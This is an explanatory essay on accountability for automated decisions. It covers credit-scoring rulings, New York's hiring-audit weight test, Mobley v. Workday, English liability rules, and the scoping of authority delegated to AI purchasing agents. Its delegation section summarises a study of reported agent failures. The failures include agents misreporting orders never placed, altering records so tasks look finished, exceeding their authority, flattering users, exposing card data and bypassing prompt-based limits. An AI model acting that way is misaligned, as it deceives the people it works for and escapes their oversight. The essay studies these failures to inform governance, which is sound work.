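That model belongs to the bank, whereas the SCHUFA case involved three parties. A bank that calculates the score itself cannot claim that another company has the information, so the argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker. The score might still meet all three conditions of Article 22, but the judgment does not settle whether it does.

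An article on Verfassungsblog welcomed the judgment but noted that the same score is a decision if one bank relies on it almost entirely, and merely information if another bank considers it alongside other factors. The agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it cannot know how its customers will use the score. SCHUFA could make lenders promise not to refuse anyone because of the score alone, but it would depend on them to keep the promise. The article suggests treating every credit score as a decision. It cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are for.

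In February 2025 the Court of Justice gave more detail on what an explanation must contain, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. OQ had been asking for something similar since 2018. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

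### New York City's test of relative weight

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion in hiring and promotion. The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must get a bias audit from an independent auditor and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40 percent of Hispanic women and 50 percent of the most selected group, the "impact ratio" for Hispanic women is 0.8.

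In 2023 New York City defined when a tool "substantially" assists an employer's decision. The law covers a score, ranking or other simple output if the employer relies on it alone, weights it "more than any other criterion", or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

| Weights in the hiring decision (percent) | Covered because of its weight? |
|---|---|
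| AI score 34, interview 33, written test 33 | Yes |
| AI score 50, interview 50 | No |
| AI score 40, interview 41, references 19 | No |
| AI score 15, six other criteria at about 14 each | Yes |
| Two different AI scores at 50 each | No, neither |

Civil-society groups warned the city about this. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital-rights nonprofit, said that a tool with 40 percent of the weight might escape the rules while one with 15 percent was covered. It argued that a tool can assist "substantially" without being the most important factor, and proposed covering any output that is an important or significant factor. It also objected that employers would not have to reveal their weights, which makes it hard for rejected candidates to challenge a claim of exemption. Tools that target job advertisements or search résumé databases would not be covered either, because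 the rules protect only people who have applied for a specific job.

The city revised its proposal but kept the test. Schwarz (2023), testifying for the New York Civil Liberties Union in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, called it absurd that the test would cover neither tool if an employer used two with equal weight. Such an employer could automate the whole decision without an audit.

Unlike the final rule, the first draft, as quoted by the Center for Democracy & Technology, also covered outputs that "modify" other conclusions. That word might have brought the 50/50 tool within the rule, because averaging an AI score with an interview score nearly always modifies the interviewer's conclusion. It is debatable whether a score that tips an average "overrules" the interviewer.

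An employer can also escape the weight test by changing its paperwork. In the 34/33/33 case, it could record the interview and the written test as one "human assessment" worth 66 percent, and the AI score would no longer have the largest weight. The official weights may be misleading even when nobody tries to evade the rule. If interviewers give nearly everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, and the AI's scores range from 1 to 10, the AI's scores determine most of the ranking even if the two are weighted equally.

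The test does have the practical advantage that an employer can apply it before screening any candidates. Finding out whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score, by contrast, requires a record of how the bank used it.

### Tests of human involvement

Other lawmakers have focused on what the human does. Under regulations California approved in September 2025, a business avoids the rules on automated decisions if a human knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

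Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, covered much more. An AI output counted as a "substantial factor" if it assisted in an important decision and could alter the result, even if a human had studied the case thoroughly. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect. The wording given here for all three places is as first adopted, and later amendments may have changed it.

A hiring tool that carried half the weight in a decision would easily have met Colorado's original test. Under the California and UK tests, the result would depend on the person using the tool. California's test resembles three of the conditions for holding a loan officer answerable: authority, information from outside the model, and at least some understanding of its output. It sets no minimum time for a review and does not protect a reviewer who disagrees. The UK wording is more flexible but gives employers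 less guidance.

### Suing the vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*

The SCHUFA judgment put privacy duties on the maker of a score. An American lawsuit may determine whether the maker of screening software can also be liable for discrimination when other companies do the hiring. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's recruitment platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing for the hiring company.

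Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of the case proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software carries out that function.

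Many vendors would still not be agents. Lin explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others. On this approach, a tool could carry too little weight in a hiring decision to need an audit in New York and still make its vendor liable.

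Lin, like the Court of Justice, was worried about a gap in the law. She imagined a vendor that deliberately builds a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law did not reach the vendor, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin also held that employers cannot escape liability by delegating their hiring.

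Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself had intended to discriminate. The remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Workday argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring such claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin allowed those claims, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

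In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead, even for people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she relied on the allegation that Workday had acted from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that it could not be liable if its customer would not be. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that she rejected this because an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

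The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, which it said could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer chose and configured its own features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

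Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This means little without the rejection rates, since most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The objection about missing scores is stronger, because an applicant can hardly prove that a score caused a rejection without evidence that a score existed. Workday or the employer probably has any record of one.

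### Who pays when several parties contributed

In a claim for compensation, a judge may have to decide who is liable and how much each party pays. English law normally requires the claimant to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach, which can be difficult when several failings combine.

Suppose the correct combined forecast for an applicant was 0.90, and the bank lends at 0.80 or above. A data supplier, the model's developer and the bank each make a careless mistake, and each mistake lowers the forecast by 0.06. With one mistake, the forecast would have been 0.84, and the bank would have lent. With two, it would have been 0.78, which is already too low, and with all three it is 0.72. The supplier can correctly say that the bank would have refused the loan even without its mistake, and the other two can say the same about theirs. Under the usual test, the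 applicant might lose against all three.

The principle of "material contribution to damage" may help the applicant. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that it applies when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant then has to show only that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. Judges already use the principle in cases of industrial disease and medical negligence, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said in its July 2026 statement that there is no reason in principle not to use it for AI. The applicant would still have to prove that each party owed a duty of care, which is often hard when the loss is purely financial.

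Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of the three a responsibility of 1/2, because each mistake would become decisive if one of the others were absent. The legal principle also prevents wrongdoers from avoiding responsibility by blaming each other, though it does not depend on a score.

Mills & Reeve, another law firm, distinguishes this principle from one that lets a claimant succeed by showing that the defendant materially increased the risk of injury. That second principle applies only in some cases, most famously those about asbestos. The Taskforce thinks judges could use either principle for AI where the usual test is impractical.

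When several parties are liable for the same harm, English law usually makes each of them liable for all of it. The claimant can collect the full amount from one party, which can then seek contributions from the others. Shoosmiths describes the Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool. The trust cannot defeat a patient's claim by blaming the developer, but it could seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

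Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share. Say the applicant lost €12,000, and a judge puts the supplier's share at 50 percent, the bank's at 30 and the developer's at 20. If the supplier is bankrupt, the applicant recovers only €6,000. Under joint liability, the applicant can collect the full €12,000 from the bank. If the bank and the developer then split the supplier's part in proportion to their own shares, the bank pays €7,200 in total and the developer €4,800.

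Joint liability makes the bank, rather than the applicant, bear a bankrupt supplier's share of the loss. This can seem unfair if the bank contributed little, but the applicant did nothing wrong, and the bank chose the supplier and could have checked its finances or required it to have insurance. The case for making each defendant pay only its own share is stronger when a defendant could not have influenced or even known about the others. English judges adopted this approach for some asbestos claims in 2006, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, later that year.

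A claimant's own carelessness, known as contributory negligence, can reduce the award. The reduction depends on how much the claimant was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's view that contributory negligence can never be a complete defence. The Taskforce's examples include following an AI's driving route despite knowing that it leads through serious and avoidable hazards, ignoring an AI system's warnings, and failing to step in when errors first appear. According to Mills & Reeve, people who use AI outside business are less likely to be found negligent.

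A loan officer's carelessness would not reduce the applicant's award, because contributory negligence concerns the conduct of the person who suffered the harm. It could reduce the bank's award if the bank sued. Suppose the bank loses €100,000 on bad loans and sues the developer over a faulty model, but its officers approved those loans despite warnings that the model's confidence was low. If a judge reduced the damages by 40 percent, the bank would recover €60,000. The reduction need not match the officers' share in causing the loss, since the judge must also consider how careless they were.

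### Whether tests of weight invite token review

Adding a token reviewer often costs a company less than complying with the rules. An employer in New York City whose tool would otherwise be the only criterion could ask a manager to rate each candidate and give that rating half the weight. The tool would then fall outside the weight test. If the manager sees the AI's score first and copies it, the AI still makes the decision, but under the manager's name. The city's rule also covers employers that rely solely on the tool's output. A candidate could argue that copying amounts to this, but would need evidence of how the manager arrived at the ratings.

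The SCHUFA test is harder to evade when another company supplies the score. If a bank had an officer sign every refusal, the score would still count as the decision, because the Court looked at how often a low score led to a refusal. To avoid that outcome, the bank would have to lend to some people with low scores. But it could do so through a few arbitrary approvals, which would make its lending worse without giving anyone a proper review.

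Tests of human involvement have the right aim but are difficult to check from outside. A reviewer may have the training and formal authority that California requires but only two minutes for each file. The EU AI Act's oversight duties will have a similar weakness once they apply. Still, not every added reviewer will be a sham. Some companies will hire proper reviewers to avoid the rules on automated decisions, and their applicants will benefit.

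Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive by requiring basic explanations and bias audits whenever a score is used in an important decision, however much weight it has. This is close to a suggestion on Verfassungsblog for credit scores. The requirement would cost more, and some audits would cover tools that hardly affect anyone. The right to a human review could still depend on whether a person had already judged the case, but the organisation claiming the exemption should have to prove that someone had, since it sets the reviewers' workload and keeps the records.

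## Delegated decisions: how scope is set and what the delegator still answers for

Delegated ownership differs from token review in that a decision can take effect before any person has seen the case. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) defines a delegate as an AI agent that a person uses to take an action without reviewing its choice. The person has influence by setting the scope beforehand and checking what happened afterwards.

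Suppose an office manager tells an AI purchasing agent to buy office supplies from four specific sellers, up to $500 an order, until Friday. The agent can log in to the sellers' websites and has a company card number.

### The parts of a grant

A full grant of authority has seven parts, and the manager's instruction covers only four of them.

| Part | What the manager decided | What remains unclear |
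|---|---|---|
| Task | Buy office supplies | Whether a coffee machine counts |
| Resources | Four sellers and the company card | Whether goods from other shops on a seller's website count |
| Limits | $500 an order | How much the agent may spend in total |
| Duration | Until Friday | Whether the agent may start a monthly subscription on Thursday |
| Conditions | Nothing | Whether the agent may buy when the cupboard is full |
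| Reporting | Nothing | When the manager will learn of a mistake |
| Further delegation | Nothing | Whether the agent may pass the shopping to another agent |

Where the manager decided nothing, the software's default settings or the agent's own judgment determine what happens. The per-order limit also doesn't cap total spending, so the agent could place 40 orders of $490 by Friday and spend $19,600 without breaking it. A weekly limit of $2,000 would prevent this.

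IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. The purchasing agent has a small action-space, since it can only order from four sellers, but a lot of autonomy, since it chooses what to buy. Removing a seller would shrink the action-space without changing the autonomy. To reduce the autonomy, the manager could give the agent a shopping list or insist on approving orders above $200. If the manager approved every order, the agent would only be an adviser, and the manager would be the sole owner of each purchasing decision.

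### How much authority passes to the agent

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) classifies delegations by the authority the agent receives. Under full delegation, the agent may do anything the manager may do. Scoped delegation covers only some of the manager's actions or resources, such as orders from four sellers. Conditional delegation holds only in certain circumstances, such as when stock is low or before an expiry date. Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times the authority can be passed on. With a depth of zero, the agent must do the work itself. With a depth of one, it can use a sub-agent, but the sub-agent can't use another. A company can also require several people to approve a delegation. These types can be combined. The manager's instruction, for example, is both scoped and conditional, with no stated depth.

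A sub-agent may not receive more authority than its delegator holds. The purchasing agent cannot let a sub-agent spend $800 an order, because it does not have that authority itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, goes further and recommends giving a sub-agent only the authority its task requires. A sub-agent that compares paper prices needs access to the sellers' pages but not to the company card. Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation".

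The rule is easy to get wrong with money. If the agent has $2,000 left for the week and gives two sub-agents $1,500 each, neither has more authority than the agent, but together they can spend $3,000, so the limit has to apply to the shared total. It can also be unclear which of two grants is narrower. Permission to buy $300 of toner from one seller is not a subset of permission to buy $500 of paper from another. Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to the policy's designer.

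Ibrahim and Li's system checks authority each time an agent acts. The agent may proceed only if it is working within the right scope and a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who has the permission. If a manager delegates purchasing to an agent and loses that permission on Wednesday, the agent loses it too. An ordinary access token, a digital pass that lets software act for a user, keeps its original contents and might work until Friday unless someone cancelled it. Ibrahim and Li proved that their rules give agents access only through chains of valid delegations and leave people's existing permissions intact. They also measured how much the extra checks slow a system down, but neither the proof nor the measurements show that an agent with valid access will buy the right thing.

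### What credentials and logs can prove

A good record shows who granted the authority, to which agent, within what limits and until when. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose digital credentials that tie an agent's actions to a responsible human for a limited time. The credentials are meant to prevent owners from disowning what their agents did, and to catch agents that use a permission they never received, overspend their budget or keep going after their time is up. Some payment systems already work similarly. Under AP2, a payment protocol that Tomašev and colleagues discuss, a user signs a "mandate" that authorises an agent to spend money and leaves an audit trail.

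The company could use a signed mandate and the sellers' invoices to show that the agent ordered $480 of toner on Wednesday, within its limits, but not to show what the manager meant by "office supplies" or whether "up to $500 an order" was meant to keep the whole week's spending low. The signature proves only that somebody used the manager's key, perhaps without reading the terms.

Greenwood and colleagues use a shopping agent to explain why clearer instructions only partly solve this. The user knows her own preferences and how urgently she needs the item, while the agent knows more about the market, and neither can tell the other everything they know. In their model, the user has to make a single decision about whether to delegate all the cases that look the same to her. The manager likewise delegated all "orders under $500", although some are much riskier than others in ways that don't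 show in the price.

The agent's account of its reasons may be unreliable too, so the company should keep the manager's exact words, any questions the agent asked, and records the agent does not control, such as card statements. If the agent asked whether refurbished cartridges were acceptable and the manager never replied, the record of that question is better evidence of who was at fault than a signature.

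### Matching the scope to the task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that a delegator should consider, including its complexity, cost and duration. The most useful for setting a scope are criticality (how serious a failure would be), reversibility (whether someone can undo the effects) and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result). Reordering the usual office paper is a good task to delegate by all three standards. Choosing a chair for an employee with a back injury is a poor one, since a mistake could hurt someone and nobody can check the choice by looking at the invoice.

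Under this proposal, trusted agents would have standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would have access only while it performs the task, with human approval where appropriate. If a result is too hard to check, the task would be split until each part can be checked. When the task is buying a chair for an employee, this works for the price, size and delivery date. But splitting the task can't produce a test of whether the chair will suit the employee's back, so someone has to ask the employee.

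IMDA recommends considering similar factors, and warns that a purchase can be hard to reverse because it creates obligations to others. A $500 limit caps the cost of a bad order but doesn't make it easier to cancel, so the manager could also restrict the agent to returnable goods.

Dayos, a software firm in one of IMDA's case studies, set the scope of its internal IT agent by scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but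 gives no error rates, so we can't tell whether it set the scope well. Letting the agent reset passwords without approval is debatable, because an impostor could copy data from an account before anyone reversed the reset.

A limit also needs something other than the agent to enforce it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers system-level controls to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". If the bank declines every charge above $500, the limit holds even when the agent misreads the manager's message.

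### Long chains and liability firebreaks

In organisation theory, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders they carry out without question. Tomašev and colleagues think this zone is very wide in current AI agents, which comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule. So in a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass orders on without asking whether they still make sense.

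Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second agent to find cheap toner, and the second asks a third for the cheapest cartridge of a certain size. The third picks one that voids the warranty on the company's printers. Each request was harmless, but nobody mentioned that the warranty mattered. If each handover preserved the manager's meaning 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five handovers in a chain would preserve it only 77 percent of the time.

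Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a human to confirm them. They recognise that too many questions would cause alarm fatigue, in which people approve everything out of habit. They would therefore have agents ask more often when uncertainty or the stakes are high.

They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. Without a firebreak, claims would pass along the chain one contract at a time. The company would claim against the provider of the second agent, which would then claim against the provider of the third.

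An AI cannot bear liability, so a firm would have to assume it for the agent. This kind of firebreak is essentially insurance, and is only as good as the firm's contract and ability to pay. The agent can avoid this problem by stopping to ask the manager, but that returns the decision to someone who may know nothing about the third agent. Asking can still be the better option, because the manager may know about the warranty.

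Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the delegator, who assigns a task, from the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. When a company's AI purchasing agent assigns a task to a second agent, the purchasing agent is the delegator, but the company is still the principal. The distinction matters because an inquiry that stopped at the delegator would reach only the AI and not the company it acts for.

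Most of the DeepMind framework is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. Some of the components exist, including signed mandates and protocols for agents to find and instruct one another, but they have large gaps. AP2 can cap the loss from a bad purchase but cannot check whether the purchase was any good. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets an agent mark its own task complete without further verification. The argument for setting scope by reversibility is persuasive, but this work does not show how many losses doing so would prevent, or whether firebreaks would work.

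### How delegations go wrong

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) provides better evidence about failures. It uses 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers counted a delegation failure when an agent departed from the user's expectations about how to carry out a task, and excluded cases where it lacked the ability. They worked out 23 categories of failure in seven groups, and an AI classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

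| Group | Share of reported failures | What a purchasing agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Compare paper prices for six hours and order nothing |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignore an instruction to buy recycled paper |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Report an order it never placed |
| Autonomy boundary | 15.7% | Order a desk as well as supplies |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Agree that an overpriced seller is a bargain |
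| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Send the card number to a stranger |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Change the stock record so that the task looks finished |

The examples in the last column are invented. Only the autonomy boundary group, about one report in six, mainly concerns how much authority the agent used, and even that group includes agents that asked permission too often. Most of the other failures could happen while an agent stayed within the authority it was given. A tighter scope would not have stopped the agent from comparing prices for six hours. But some users probably wrote their limits as instructions, and reports of agents ignoring them could fall under adherence.

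These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. People post about what annoys them, and many of the forums are for programmers. In a check against human judgments of 95 posts, the classifier's labels were usually right (average precision of 95 percent), but it missed about a third of what it should have found.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read scenarios for five categories of failure and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence, but only one of 14 had seen an agent expose information. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it. The same was true of how often participants recalled a failure before reading the scenarios, when only about half could describe a specific case. A company that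 asks its staff what has gone wrong with an agent may therefore get a very incomplete list.

The participants tended to think that more serious failures, such as bypassing a security control or taking a consequential action without asking, were harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These are opinions from 14 to 17 people per category, and participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it. If the participants are even roughly right, a manager who relies on reading through the week's orders will miss some of the worst problems. Limits that the agent can't change offer better protection. Yet the most common longer-term remedy that participants had used or said they would use was to change the instructions, the kind of control that IMDA trusts least.

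### What the delegator answers for

Inside the scope, the manager answers for the policy and its foreseeable results. If the agent buys $480 of toner that does not fit the company's printers, the manager should be able to explain why nobody gave the agent a list of those printers, but can't be expected to explain why it chose that cartridge. The executive who set the bank's handoff threshold similarly answered for mistakes in files they had never seen.

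Some bad results within the scope are unforeseeable. If a seller with a ten-year record of good service ships counterfeit toner, the manager is still the right person to ask about it but deserves no blame.

Suppose an agent with a $500 spending limit buys a $900 chair. The manager did not authorise the purchase but still answers for choosing the agent, setting its limits and supervising it. If the limit existed only in the prompt, the manager should explain why nothing else enforced it. If the bank had promised to block larger charges and failed to, the bank has more to explain. If the agent had already broken its limit on Monday and nobody checked until Friday, the main failure was supervision. Whether the company must pay for the chair is a separate legal question that depends partly on the authority the agent appeared to have.

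The agent might also keep buying on Saturday. Ferreira distinguishes the mandate, the authority to act for someone, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. A customer can hold the mandate while a vendor runs the agent. Ferreira says the principal answers while the mandate is in force and the owner answers when nobody holds one, so the vendor would answer for Saturday's orders. This seems right if the vendor had promised to stop the agent on Friday. But if the vendor had offered an automatic expiry date and the manager never switched it on, most of the fault is the manager's.

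### Whether a narrower scope means less to answer for

With a weekly limit of $2,000 added, the manager's grant is narrower than an instruction to "buy whatever the office needs". If software enforces the limit, the grant puts at most $2,000 at risk in a week, so the manager has less possible harm to answer for.

The duties do not shrink in the same way, because the manager still has to choose a suitable agent and check on it. The manager also has fewer excuses under the narrow grant, since anyone can foresee most of what might go wrong with four sellers and a week's worth of stationery. A particular mistake is harder to foresee under the broad grant, but this does little to excuse the manager, who chose to hand over authority with unpredictable results. If unpredictability were a good excuse, managers could protect themselves by giving vaguer instructions.

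A narrow scope also makes a breach easier to identify. A $900 order clearly breaches a $500 limit, but people could disagree about whether it breaches an instruction to buy what the office needs.

This advantage can disappear when a company has many agents. IMDA advises against giving one OpenClaw agent unrestricted access, and prefers several agents with narrow rules. Suppose ten departments each have a purchasing agent with a weekly limit of $2,000, and all ten respond to a rumoured paper shortage by spending their full limit on paper for the same storeroom. Every agent stayed within its scope, but the company has spent $20,000 on paper it may not need, and no department head authorised the total. IMDA warns about poor coordination between agents and about "agent sprawl", the spread of agents without central management. Narrow permissions make individual breaches easier to trace, but someone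 also has to answer for their combined effect.

### The responsibility gap

So far, it has been possible to find somebody who should answer for each bad purchase. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that for some machines this is impossible. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is fairly responsible for something only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
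2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator how it will behave. The operator is responsible for the results when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular case, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.
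4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has more information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control to be fairly responsible for what it does.

Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but it could not have predicted or prevented this delay. Matthias adds that society cannot realistically give up machines like this, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap.

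A purchasing agent may not learn in this way, since a language model does not normally retrain itself while making purchases. But it can still be unpredictable, because it has to interpret vague instructions, it reads web pages that may contain misleading or malicious text, and its vendor may replace the underlying model while the agent is in use. The argument can therefore apply without the claim about learning.

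Defenders of "meaningful human control" reply that control does not require predicting every action. The manager has decided where the agent can shop, how much it can spend and when it must stop, even without knowing which brand of paper it will choose. On their view, people have enough control if the system responds to their reasons and limits, and if someone who understands it can step in.

The reply fails when a person has formal control but can't exercise it, as with the loan officer who had 200 files a day. A manager with 50 agents that each place ten orders a day would need more than eight hours to spend one minute on each order. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such a person may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. Whoever gave the manager 50 agents should answer for the lack of supervision.

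Another reply is that people who knowingly take a risk can be responsible for what follows, even if they could not predict the details. If the company knows that 2 percent of the agent's orders are wrong and the agent places 200 orders, it should expect about four mistakes. It can set aside money and arrange returns without knowing which orders will be wrong. Matthias says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. That is true of blame for a particular error, but the company needs the statistic to decide whether to take the risk.

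Matthias partly anticipates this reply. In a note, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and says there may have been no safe alternative. The lack of an alternative is a reasonable defence for another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist, but a poor one for the purchasing agent, because an employee could have ordered the toner.

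The argument from risk-taking does not apply to an employee whose boss ordered them to use the agent, and it weakens if the vendor hid the error rate. It also supports blame less clearly than it supports a duty to explain and perhaps to compensate. When something bizarre happens despite every reasonable precaution, as with the Law Commission's household robot, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

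His argument is strongest when applied to blame for a particular action. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The manager may deserve no blame for the wrong toner but can still explain why the company delegated its shopping, and a legislature can require compensation without finding anyone at fault.

### Too many answerable parties

The opposite worry is that too many people are answerable and each can blame the others. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists seven kinds of party among whom responsibility for an agent may need to be divided, from model developers to end users and affected third parties.

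The wrong toner order could easily involve most of these. The seller's page listed the wrong printer, the model misread a product code, and the vendor had not tested the agent on printer supplies. The IT department connected it to the company card without adding a list of printers, and the manager did not check the order. Each has something to explain, but each can also say, with some justification, that the mistake would have been harmless if another had done their job.

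When five parties are answerable, a company or a legislature has to decide who answers first, whereas closing Matthias's gap means making someone answerable when nobody is. IMDA asks organisations to allocate responsibilities clearly, internally and in their contracts with suppliers. The January 2026 version of its framework advises linking an agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

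The Singapore government's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), emphasises that "humans are ultimately accountable", but a seller with a disputed invoice needs to know which person will answer. The company could name the office manager in the grant as the person who answers first, with a deputy when the manager is away. The manager would have to find out what happened and, where necessary, get an explanation from the vendor or the IT department, but would not have to accept all the blame.

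## Legal liability when an AI agent acts within and outside its scope

As the person who answers first, the office manager has to explain a bad order, but that doesn't determine who pays for it. The seller never saw the manager's instructions and wants to be paid. When a human employee places the order, courts settle such disputes under the law of agency, which is the obvious place to look for rules about AI agents.

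*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. Agency is a consensual relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, may affect the principal's legal relations while staying under the principal's control. Agency usually involves a third party too. In the purchasing example, the company is the principal and the seller is the third party.

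### A human buyer's authority

Suppose the company's buyer is a person with the same instructions as the AI: four sellers, up to $500 an order, until Friday.

The buyer has actual authority to do whatever they reasonably believe the company wants, judging by what the company has said or done. If the buyer orders $480 of toner that does not fit the printers, the company still has to pay because the order was within that authority. The company might have a claim against the seller for misdescribing the toner, or against the buyer for carelessness.

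If the buyer instead places an $800 order with a seller who doesn't know about the limit, the buyer has no actual authority but may have apparent authority. This exists when the seller reasonably believes that the buyer has authority, and the belief comes from something the company said or did. For example, the company may have introduced the buyer as its purchasing officer, or paid earlier invoices for $700 without complaint. The company then owes the $800, because it could easily have told the seller about the limit, and the seller had little reason to ask. If a new seller relied only on the buyer's own assurances, the company can refuse to pay, and the seller can generally sue the buyer for claiming authority the buyer did not have.

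An order that nobody authorised can still bind the company if the company later ratifies it. If the seller knew about the $500 limit and shipped an $800 shredder anyway, the company can send it back. But if the manager reads the invoice, understands what happened and puts the shredder to use, the company has accepted the order and must pay as though it had authorised the purchase from the start. It can't keep the shredder and pay only $500, because ratification covers the whole deal. A receptionist who unpacks the box without knowing the price has not ratified the order.

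### Where the analogy fails

An AI purchasing agent is not an agent under the Restatement's definition, because software cannot consent to act for anyone. It also can't owe the company obedience, care or loyalty, and nobody can sue it. A human buyer who knowingly exceeds the limit must compensate the company for its loss, at least in principle. Few employers would sue over $800, but they can dismiss the buyer. Neither the company nor the new seller who relied on the AI's statements has such a claim against the AI.

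The company's best alternative is to claim against the vendor that supplied the agent, but that claim depends on their contract. IMDA warns in its May 2026 paper on legal responsibility that parties with more bargaining power can disclaim liability for many incidents simply by stating that agents may behave unexpectedly.

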